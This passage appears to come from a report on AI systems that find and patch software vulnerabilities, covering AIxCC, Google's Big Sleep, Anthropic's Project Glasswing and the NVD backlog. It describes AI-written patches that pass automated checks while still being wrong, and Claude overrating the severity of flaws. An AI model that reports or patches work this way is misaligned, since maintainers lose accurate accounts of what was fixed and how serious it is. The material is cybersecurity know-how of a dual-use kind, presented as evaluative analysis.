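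Recall could be quite different on naturally occurring flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found more than half of the planted flaws within hours, and in a project that OSS-Fuzz has covered for years, most natural flaws that easy to find would already be gone. The changes containing planted flaws were also short, at no more than 1,407 lines, while some unaltered changes in the competition ran to many thousands. A few planted flaws were deliberate back doors with a label in the code that gave them away. But the organisers hid some planted flaws behind several layers of encryption or encoding, which would rarely obscure a natural bug. Even so, 86% recall is probably too optimistic for natural flaws in well-tested projects, though the competition results can't show by how much.

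The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics eventually reproduced 27. There is no recall figure for the unplanted flaws.

Some of the 27 were not security problems. The documentation for Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warns developers to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when the library processes a file, so its maintainers don't treat an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the flaws, which the project hadn't yet fixed. A reproducible crash is much better evidence than a classifier's label, but somebody still has to compare it with the project's documented behavior.

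### Big Sleep

Big Sleep, Google's best-known system, worked on unaltered software from its first published find. It began as Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced in June 2024. They worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, and wanted a language model to follow the systematic approach of a human researcher. They hoped it would eventually find flaws that fuzzing can't. Naptime became Big Sleep when Project Zero began working with Google DeepMind.

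Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real find that autumn, a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite. Team Atlanta's system had found a less serious SQLite bug at the AIxCC semifinal, which prompted Google to try the same target. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes elsewhere in the code. This task, called variant analysis, is much narrower than searching a whole program for flaws. The agent could browse the code and run SQLite under a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs.

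Big Sleep started from a code change, but the flaw it found was only loosely related to that change. Its explanation of the flaw was vague at first and became clear and accurate once the program crashed. The maintainers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it reached any official release.

The researchers then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it sounds, because they used a general-purpose fuzzer. Such fuzzers work poorly on database queries, most of which become invalid after a random change. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw because one fuzz target left out the affected feature and another contained an older version of the code. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Still, the find showed that even Gemini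 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, could discover a serious flaw in heavily tested software.

In July 2025 Google said that attackers already knew of another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and were about to use it. Google Cloud credits the discovery to Big Sleep together with Google's threat-intelligence group, and says that Google stopped the attack before it began. It believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* also attributes the claim about the attackers to Google. The agent's share of the credit is unclear, because the threat-intelligence group may have told it roughly where to look.

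Big Sleep's latest public count appears to be 20 flaws, from August 2025. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists Redis, a popular in-memory database, among the affected projects and describes the flaws' potential impact as ranging from low to high. Google withheld the details until maintainers could fix the flaws. A 2026 figure of more than 100 serious flaws in two days is for a separate tool from Google's security firm Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, that tool had produced tens of thousands of findings over ten months, 12 of which had received CVE identifiers.

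### The competition systems after their release

All seven finalists released their systems as open source, but for months hardly anyone else could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSS-CRS* that each system depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down. The winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, who also have ties to Team Atlanta, moved its main bug-finding parts to a common platform that runs on one large computer. Moving each part took only a few days' work.

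They ran the result on eight OSS-Fuzz projects for up to a day each, with at most $50 of language-model use per run. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they published, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six. This is better evidence about natural flaws than the planted ones provide, but it still does not measure recall.

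By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and DARPA had paid out $830,000 of a $1.4 million fund for this work. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain's system alone has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts both this system and the common platform.

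Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Former finalists say that their systems cost much less to run than large commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They may be right, but they stand to gain from the comparison, and a fair test would have to measure what each system finds for the same money.

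### Checking an automatic patch

A report without a fix leaves most of the work to the maintainer. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video-processing project, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches. AIxCC gave more points for patches than for crashes because a patch saves a developer more time.

Most of the finalists' systems checked a patch by rebuilding the program with it, running the input that had caused the crash, and running the project's own tests. A bad patch can pass all three checks. In the thumbnail library, the correct fix is to repair the calculation of how much memory a picture needs. A patch that reserves twice as much memory would stop the researcher's file from crashing the library, but a file with a larger error would still overrun the reserved memory. Another bad patch might refuse every picture above a certain size. That would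 stop the overrun completely, and the tests would pass if none of them used a large picture, but the shop's customers could no longer upload ordinary photographs.

Extra checks can catch the first of these patches. A system can try other inputs that trigger the same flaw, or fuzz the patched program for a few minutes to see if it still crashes. The AIxCC organisers ran each patch against the crashing inputs from every team, and *PatchIsland* reports that they later checked the submitted patches by hand. The second patch is harder to catch automatically because nothing crashes and the tests don't cover what it broke, so catching it takes someone who knows what the library is supposed to do.

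Wrong patches often pass automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from early 2025, the crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but two experts judged 20 of them wrong. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations.

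Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of newer models and agents, and the team read all 630 resulting patches. The best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code. About 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, down from 38%. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. The models date from February 2026 or earlier.

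Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 of them, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 treated the symptom but not the cause, for instance by enlarging a block of memory when the real mistake was an off-by-one count. Another 28 added a check in the right place, but it was too weak.

Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches that different agents had written for the same flaw. The model was told only that every candidate had passed the automatic checks. Its choices were at least as good overall as the best single agent's patches, and three candidates were generally enough. A correct patch may stand out beside one that adds unnecessary checks or changes unrelated code. But choosing can't help when all the candidates share a mistake. For one Wireshark flaw, many of the agents wrote patches that still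 relied on a length taken from the network packet, and an attacker could set that length to anything.

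## Project Glasswing: a language model searching open-source software at scale

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic spent months running one language model, Claude Mythos Preview, on more than 1,000 live open-source projects. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, by comparison, had about six days to search copies of real projects. By November Anthropic's models had produced almost 38,000 candidate findings, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. Anthropic says so few were patched because there aren't enough people to check and fix flaws. The security company VulnCheck thinks the findings are much less valuable than Anthropic suggested.

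### The model and who could use it

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave eleven launch partners access to Mythos Preview: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan a general release, because attackers could use the model too.

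Anthropic has since widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it put a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, into its code-scanning product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train it specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. It works broadly like the systems in the previous section, checking its guesses by running the program.

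The examples Anthropic highlighted were old flaws in well-tested software. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. An old flaw is not necessarily severe, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working attack.

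They report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, or a few hundred dollars each. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is the fairer figure.

Most of the flaws Anthropic has made public are memory errors like the one in the thumbnail library. Its researchers concentrated on these partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. But the public list also includes flaws that a fuzzer would probably miss because they don't cause a crash. One flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Others are missing permission checks, like the one on the shop's order page, and one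 is in runc, a program that starts containers.

### How Anthropic checks the findings

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that professional contractors were validating every report by hand before it went to a maintainer. Six outside security firms now do this work. They reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainer. They start with the findings that look most serious.

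Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it sometimes did so at a maintainer's request. Its current description mentions such requests but does not limit direct reports to those cases.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic has published its totals on a dashboard since May and last updated them on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first version in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

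| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced, before anyone checks it. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Only 1,862 of the reviewed candidates had reached a maintainer. Some of the other valid candidates repeat flaws that Anthropic or others had already reported, but Anthropic says it has also held back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

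It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, so 63% of the reports they received had not been through the outside firms. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. A flaw counts as patched even if the maintainer never replied to the report or nobody has installed the patch yet.

The dashboard also lists 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, 733 identifiers in total. Identifiers outnumber patches because one flaw can have both kinds, and can get them before a patch exists.

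Maintainers patched flaws faster after May. The number of patches increased more than sixfold, and the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the models added about 15,000 candidates in that time, or 28 for every new patch, so the backlog grew.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow for a fix. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) made the same complaint about AI companies generally in June.

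The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them may have been fixed silently or reported more than once. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched.

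Organisations searching their own code seem to have moved faster. According to the May update, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. That is nearly three times as many as the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had patched for Anthropic by then. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid staff to fix it. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

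About 50 partners found a total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. This total is much harder to assess than the open-source figures because the partners haven't published a list that outsiders could check. The Mozilla number is the most convincing of these results because it is a count of fixes.

### What 94.2% measures

The 94.2% measures precision only for the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. It may not hold for the other 31,590, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic gave them the findings that looked most serious, and a model may well be right more often about these than about minor ones. The unreviewed findings would contain about 29,800 real flaws at 94.2% precision but about 15,800 at 50%, and the dashboard can't show which estimate is closer.

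Anthropic made a more careful projection in May. The model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. This method compares findings with the same rating, but it still assumes that the reviewed ones were typical.

A finding can also be valid in Anthropic's sense without being useful to a maintainer. The 6,009 include flaws that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" cases, in which the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it. For example, the thumbnail library might crash when a programmer gives it an absurd configuration setting. A firm could reproduce the crash and call it valid, but its maintainer might decline to fix it because no outsider can change that setting.

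Anthropic counts these cases because the firms judge each report before the maintainer has seen it, so they cannot know what the maintainer will decide. Counting them is a sensible way to measure whether the model is inventing flaws, but it gives a poor estimate of how many reports will lead to a fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The model's severity ratings have been less reliable than its claims that a flaw exists. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers were confirming only 62.4% of its high and critical ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

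The 91.5% partly reflects which flaws Anthropic chose to report first, since in May the model had given such ratings to only 27% of all candidates. But both percentages are for the same flaws, so the difference between them is good evidence that Claude overrates severity.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity works for VulnCheck and has followed the programme since it began. When Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws in April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of its findings, so outsiders had little evidence to examine. He therefore began counting the CVE records that credit Anthropic. On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the count at 442, about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVE records published so far in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of these flaws.

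Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a commercial reason to want attention for such a count. Cornelißen also has an interest, since he runs a small AI scanning service. He confirms VulnCheck's individual figures but disputes how it reads several of them. The 0.5%, for instance, leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products and fixed quietly, as well as all those still waiting for a patch. It is therefore a fair measure of what the programme had visibly achieved by November, but not of what the model had found.

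VulnCheck also reports that only 217 of the findings had been fixed, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which a maintainer has released a patch.

A delay could explain part of the difference. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, typically about 45 days after a patch, and may not mark the entry as fixed until then. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, and those windows should have closed by November, so the ledger is probably also out of date. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records also suggests that 217 is too low, because projects usually publish a record once they have a fix.

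The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that were already known should be among the 419 entries marked "withdrawn". VulnCheck takes the rise as proof of its earlier warning that other people would find and fix the same flaws first if Anthropic held findings for too long, but duplicates of Anthropic's own findings don't show that. The warning was reasonable, and Garrity had already found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

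Many of the duplicates were flaws Anthropic had already reported, so maintainers had received reports of the same flaw more than once. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates in November, which lowered its total for reports sent. The 37,966 candidates may well include many more undetected duplicates.

VulnCheck also finds it odd that Anthropic's share of valid findings rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. These trends are compatible because a repeated finding is still a real bug, but they show that the percentage is a poor measure of the burden on maintainers.

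### The OSS Scanner and curl's 45 reports

On 8 October, Anthropic introduced its OSS Scanner in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join get free periodic scans and skip the queue for human review, because Anthropic sends them the findings unchecked. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

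Penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. She also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. Anthropic concedes that the scanner can rate severity too high or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

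The most detailed public account of the scanner comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes an email that arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 low and one medium. Four days later, while the maintainers were still working through them, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. Curl had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, accepted six, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

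By 18 November the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45. They accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as "just bugs", and found that three were not bugs. Following the advice in the last one would have introduced the flaw it described.

The scanner's precision on curl was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real bugs. The second figure is close to the outside firms' 94.2%, which suggests that much of the dispute over Anthropic's numbers is about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were high-quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. About 80% of them described ordinary bugs, compared with 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

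Results from one project can't settle the matter. Developers and researchers have searched curl's code for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had rated almost all the findings low, so they don't test its high and critical ratings. Results were worse for an earlier batch of five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in curl in the spring. Garrity recounts that one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

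Handling the 45 reports took a lot of work. Stenberg filed them over several days to spare his team, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. He found the reports far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work out the fix from the report. Many of the bugs were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. He is glad to have bugs reported, but may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

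### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

Within days of the April announcement, two companies that sell products in this field tested whether other models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Fort wrote *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, which has its own system for finding and fixing flaws. He gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some background on where the function's input came from. All eight spotted the flaw. Only one, the open model GPT-OSS-120b, fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concludes that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

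A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the models, which still flagged it as vulnerable. Fort repeated this test with six models, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b never flagged the repaired one, and three of the others flagged it every time. The PrimeVul pairs exposed the same failing. It makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, because a model that flags everything would get the same score.

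Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified the OpenBSD function. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it every time but named it as the main suspect only once. When Semgrep supplied only the function, most of the models did far better, and all three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run.

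When given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs, so Semgrep's summary that no model found either flaw without very revealing hints is a little harsh. A rate of two in eight could be quite useful if the system can run the program to check each guess.

The two tests are compatible. Many models can recognise these flaws when shown the right few dozen lines, but they often fail when they have to find those lines themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* stresses that AISLE never showed that a cheap model could find the flaws by searching a large codebase. Neither company had access to Mythos Preview, however, so these tests don't show how often it would have succeeded in eight tries on the same files.

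Other systems have also found flaws in real software, which is better evidence that the ability isn't confined to Mythos Preview. AISLE reports more than 180 externally validated CVEs in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 in one OpenSSL release. It used a range of models and got its best results with models not made by Anthropic. But Fort doesn't break the finds down by model, so we can't tell from them how much the small models contributed. Anthropic's previous model had found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code by February, according to TechInformed.

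OpenAI has a comparable tool, Aardvark, which TechInformed dates to late 2025, and it had a comparable model within weeks of the Glasswing announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a range of hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps in ability it has seen to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026.

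Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In July AISI found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found it well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By November the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Barry places six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

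Taken literally, a lag of that size would have put the best open-weight models near the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, by October or early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of inference because its measurements do not show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its tests also cover much more than finding flaws in source code, so a model could match Mythos Preview at that task earlier or later than the overall scores suggest.

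## The CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database under rising volume

A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE record whether a person or a model found it. There were 109,348 new records in 2026 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to complete every record in the NVD. It is now building AI tools to help, but most published tests of such tools cover the parts of a record that are easiest to get from other sources.

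### What the NVD adds to a record

A CNA writes the CVE record, and the NVD copies it automatically within about an hour. In a step called enrichment, NIST's analysts, who are contractors, then read the public information about the flaw and fill in what is missing. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) lists four enrichment tasks: scoring severity, classifying the weakness, naming the affected products and collecting references.

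An analyst scores a flaw under CVSS 3.1 by choosing a value for each of eight components. Five describe the attack, including whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account. The other three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eight values form a vector, which a fixed formula converts into a score. If the flaw in the thumbnail library let anyone on the internet take over the photo service, it would score 9.8. If only an administrator could upload pictures, one component would change and the score would be 7.2. Many organisations sort their alerts by this score, and some open a repair ticket automatically for anything critical.

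The weakness type is a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. The thumbnail flaw is an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787, which belongs to a wider family of memory errors. A company can use these numbers, for example, to find every buffer overflow among its open alerts.

Naming the affected products takes the most time. NIST keeps a dictionary of standard product names called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), and an analyst must list the affected products and versions in that format. If a product is not in the dictionary, the analyst must add it first. Even large vendors struggle with the format, so analysts often redo what vendors send. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but stopped adding product names that December, partly because they took so long. Scanners that match on these names cannot raise an alert without them. Some databases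 avoid the problem by recording flaws against software packages, without relying on the NVD.

The NVD had about 300,000 visitors a day in the spring of 2026, and they downloaded an average of 22 terabytes of data daily.

### The backlog and the decision of April 2026

The analysts generally kept up until early 2024, when NIST's enrichment contract lapsed. A larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. NIST had known about this since at least July 2022, according to the Office of Inspector General, but it did not have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until that November. CISA had also stopped contributing to the NVD's budget, after paying about half of it the year before.

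The surge in vulnerabilities that came with AI, which NIST faults this account for omitting, does not explain how the backlog began. By Epoch AI's count, about 14,700 CVE records appeared from February to May 2024, after the contract lapsed, and the backlog at the start of June was nearly as large, at around 13,000. Growth mattered more later. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025, even though NIST was working faster than ever.

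On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer aim to enrich everything. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and was still falling behind. It now gives priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out:

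- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers and container environments

Other new records still appear in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST moved backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so if it has the resources.

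Severity scores are easier to replace than product names. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program were including scores, and CISA was scoring many of the vulnerabilities that lacked them. NIST is the only federal agency that still adds product names. The thumbnail library might not qualify as critical software, so its flaw could lack a CPE name in June, when the volunteer releases the fix. The flaw would qualify for one in August, once an attack on a honeypot had put it in the KEV catalogue. If the CNA had not supplied a name, a scanner that depends on NIST's could miss the flaw until after the attacks had started.

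NIST does not always analyse priority flaws quickly either. The Office of Inspector General examined 226 flaws that were added to the KEV catalogue in 2024 and 2025 before NIST had analysed them. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday, the inspectors' own standard for timely analysis.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

CVE records increased fastest in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's monthly totals rose from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have enriched about a fifth of the November records.

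Forecasts have repeatedly been too low. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that in June the incident-response association FIRST raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 CVEs. The actual total passed that figure in September. Later that month CISA quoted a projection of 96,000, which the total passed in about the middle of November.

Some of the growth has little to do with AI. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* found that GitHub's security advisories were up 449% on the year before, because GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning identifiers to older flaws. VulnCheck's output as a CNA was up 3,119%, as it numbered flaws that nobody else had. The number of CNAs also grew, from just over 400 in 2024 to more than 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA*, and more than 530 by August 2026. Earlier growth had similar causes. Linux's developers became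 a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning identifiers to thousands of routine bug fixes. Most of the 263% rise that NIST cites also predates models that could find many flaws by themselves.

The main evidence for AI's role in 2026 is timing. The numbers began to climb steeply soon after Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations access to their most capable models in April and May. Some suppliers known to use AI also published far more records. The Apache Software Foundation, which takes part in Project Glasswing, was up more than 170% by May, according to VulnCheck. The other causes FIRST named were already having an effect by June, and the monthly total has more than doubled since then. AI therefore probably accounts for much of the later rise, but publication dates alone aren't enough to work out how much. Nor is a count of the records that credit Anthropic, because a company that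 uses a model to find a flaw in its own product need not credit the model's maker.

A finding also has to pass human review before it becomes a record, as Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security pointed out at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026). Participants described tenfold increases in the reports they received, along with more duplicates and false alarms. People with a growing workload may have been more likely to attend, so the tenfold figure may not be typical, but it suggests that reports have grown faster than records.

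In the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly recorded exploited flaws rose only 10%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). An increase in records therefore doesn't mean a proportional increase in danger.

### Predicting the missing fields

Old NVD records make good training data because each one pairs a description of a flaw with an analyst's assessment of it. The most detailed recent test is in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), where Dixit, Dong and Li trained systems on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 from 2024. The systems were given only the descriptions. One was a simple classifier based on which words and pairs of words appear. Another was Phi-3.5-mini, a language model small enough to train on a laptop in two and a half hours.

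| System | Severity level correct | Weakness type correct | All eight CVSS components correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained on NVD records | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained (sample of 2,000) | 20.8% | 25.7% | 2.4% |

Calling every flaw "medium" would get the severity level right nearly half the time, so 69.9% is a useful improvement but not a huge one. VLAI, a separate system, scored over 82% in its developers' tests. But they split their data at random, and many CVE descriptions are near-copies of one another, so the test set may contain near-copies of training examples. The same weakness inflated the scores of early code classifiers.

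The trained model's most serious error is rating flaws too high. It rated 7,568 flaws critical, but NIST rated fewer than half of those critical. A team that treated every flaw the model rated critical as an emergency would have had almost 3,900 false alarms in a year's worth of records. The model also correctly identified only 11.4% of the low-severity flaws, which are rare in the training data.

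The model often overrates a vulnerability because of what the description leaves out. If the description mentions a dangerous kind of weakness but no limiting conditions, the model tends to give the usual score for that weakness. The description of CVE-2024-0003 mentioned a "malicious user" and an "administrative service". NIST concluded that the attacker would need an administrator's rights and gave it 7.2. The model scored it as needing no account and gave it 9.8, though it got the other seven components right. On the shortest quarter of descriptions, the model got 61.7% of severity levels right, compared with about 74% on the longer half. For weakness types outside the 100 most common, it was right only 7% of the time.

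NIST's scores are judgements, and people can disagree about them. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its cybersecurity specialists score 69 flaws independently, and they chose the same vector for only eight, or 12%. NIST replied that its own analysts get months of training and double-check every score. The model's 48.8% doesn't show that it scores flaws better than the specialists, because, unlike them, it had learned NIST's scoring habits from tens of thousands of examples.

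VulnCheck offers a fairer comparison because it scores flaws regularly. It agreed with NIST on 84.4% of individual components, according to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026). The trained model agreed on 87.5% in a sample of 2,000. The two figures cover different flaws, but they suggest that the model reproduces NIST's scoring about as well as a professional CNA does. The model had the most difficulty judging whether the attacker needs an account, and NIST and VulnCheck also disagreed about this in one of their cases.

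The untrained model's results are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform, because those are far larger. They do show one way to use such models better. Untrained Phi-3.5-mini wrote a score that matched its own vector only 3.4% of the time. When Dixit and colleagues ignored the severity level it wrote and calculated one from its vector, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.5%, although the calculated scores were further from NIST's on average than the ones the model had written. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA recommended a similar approach at the CVE Program's forum, asking a model about each component of the vector separately.

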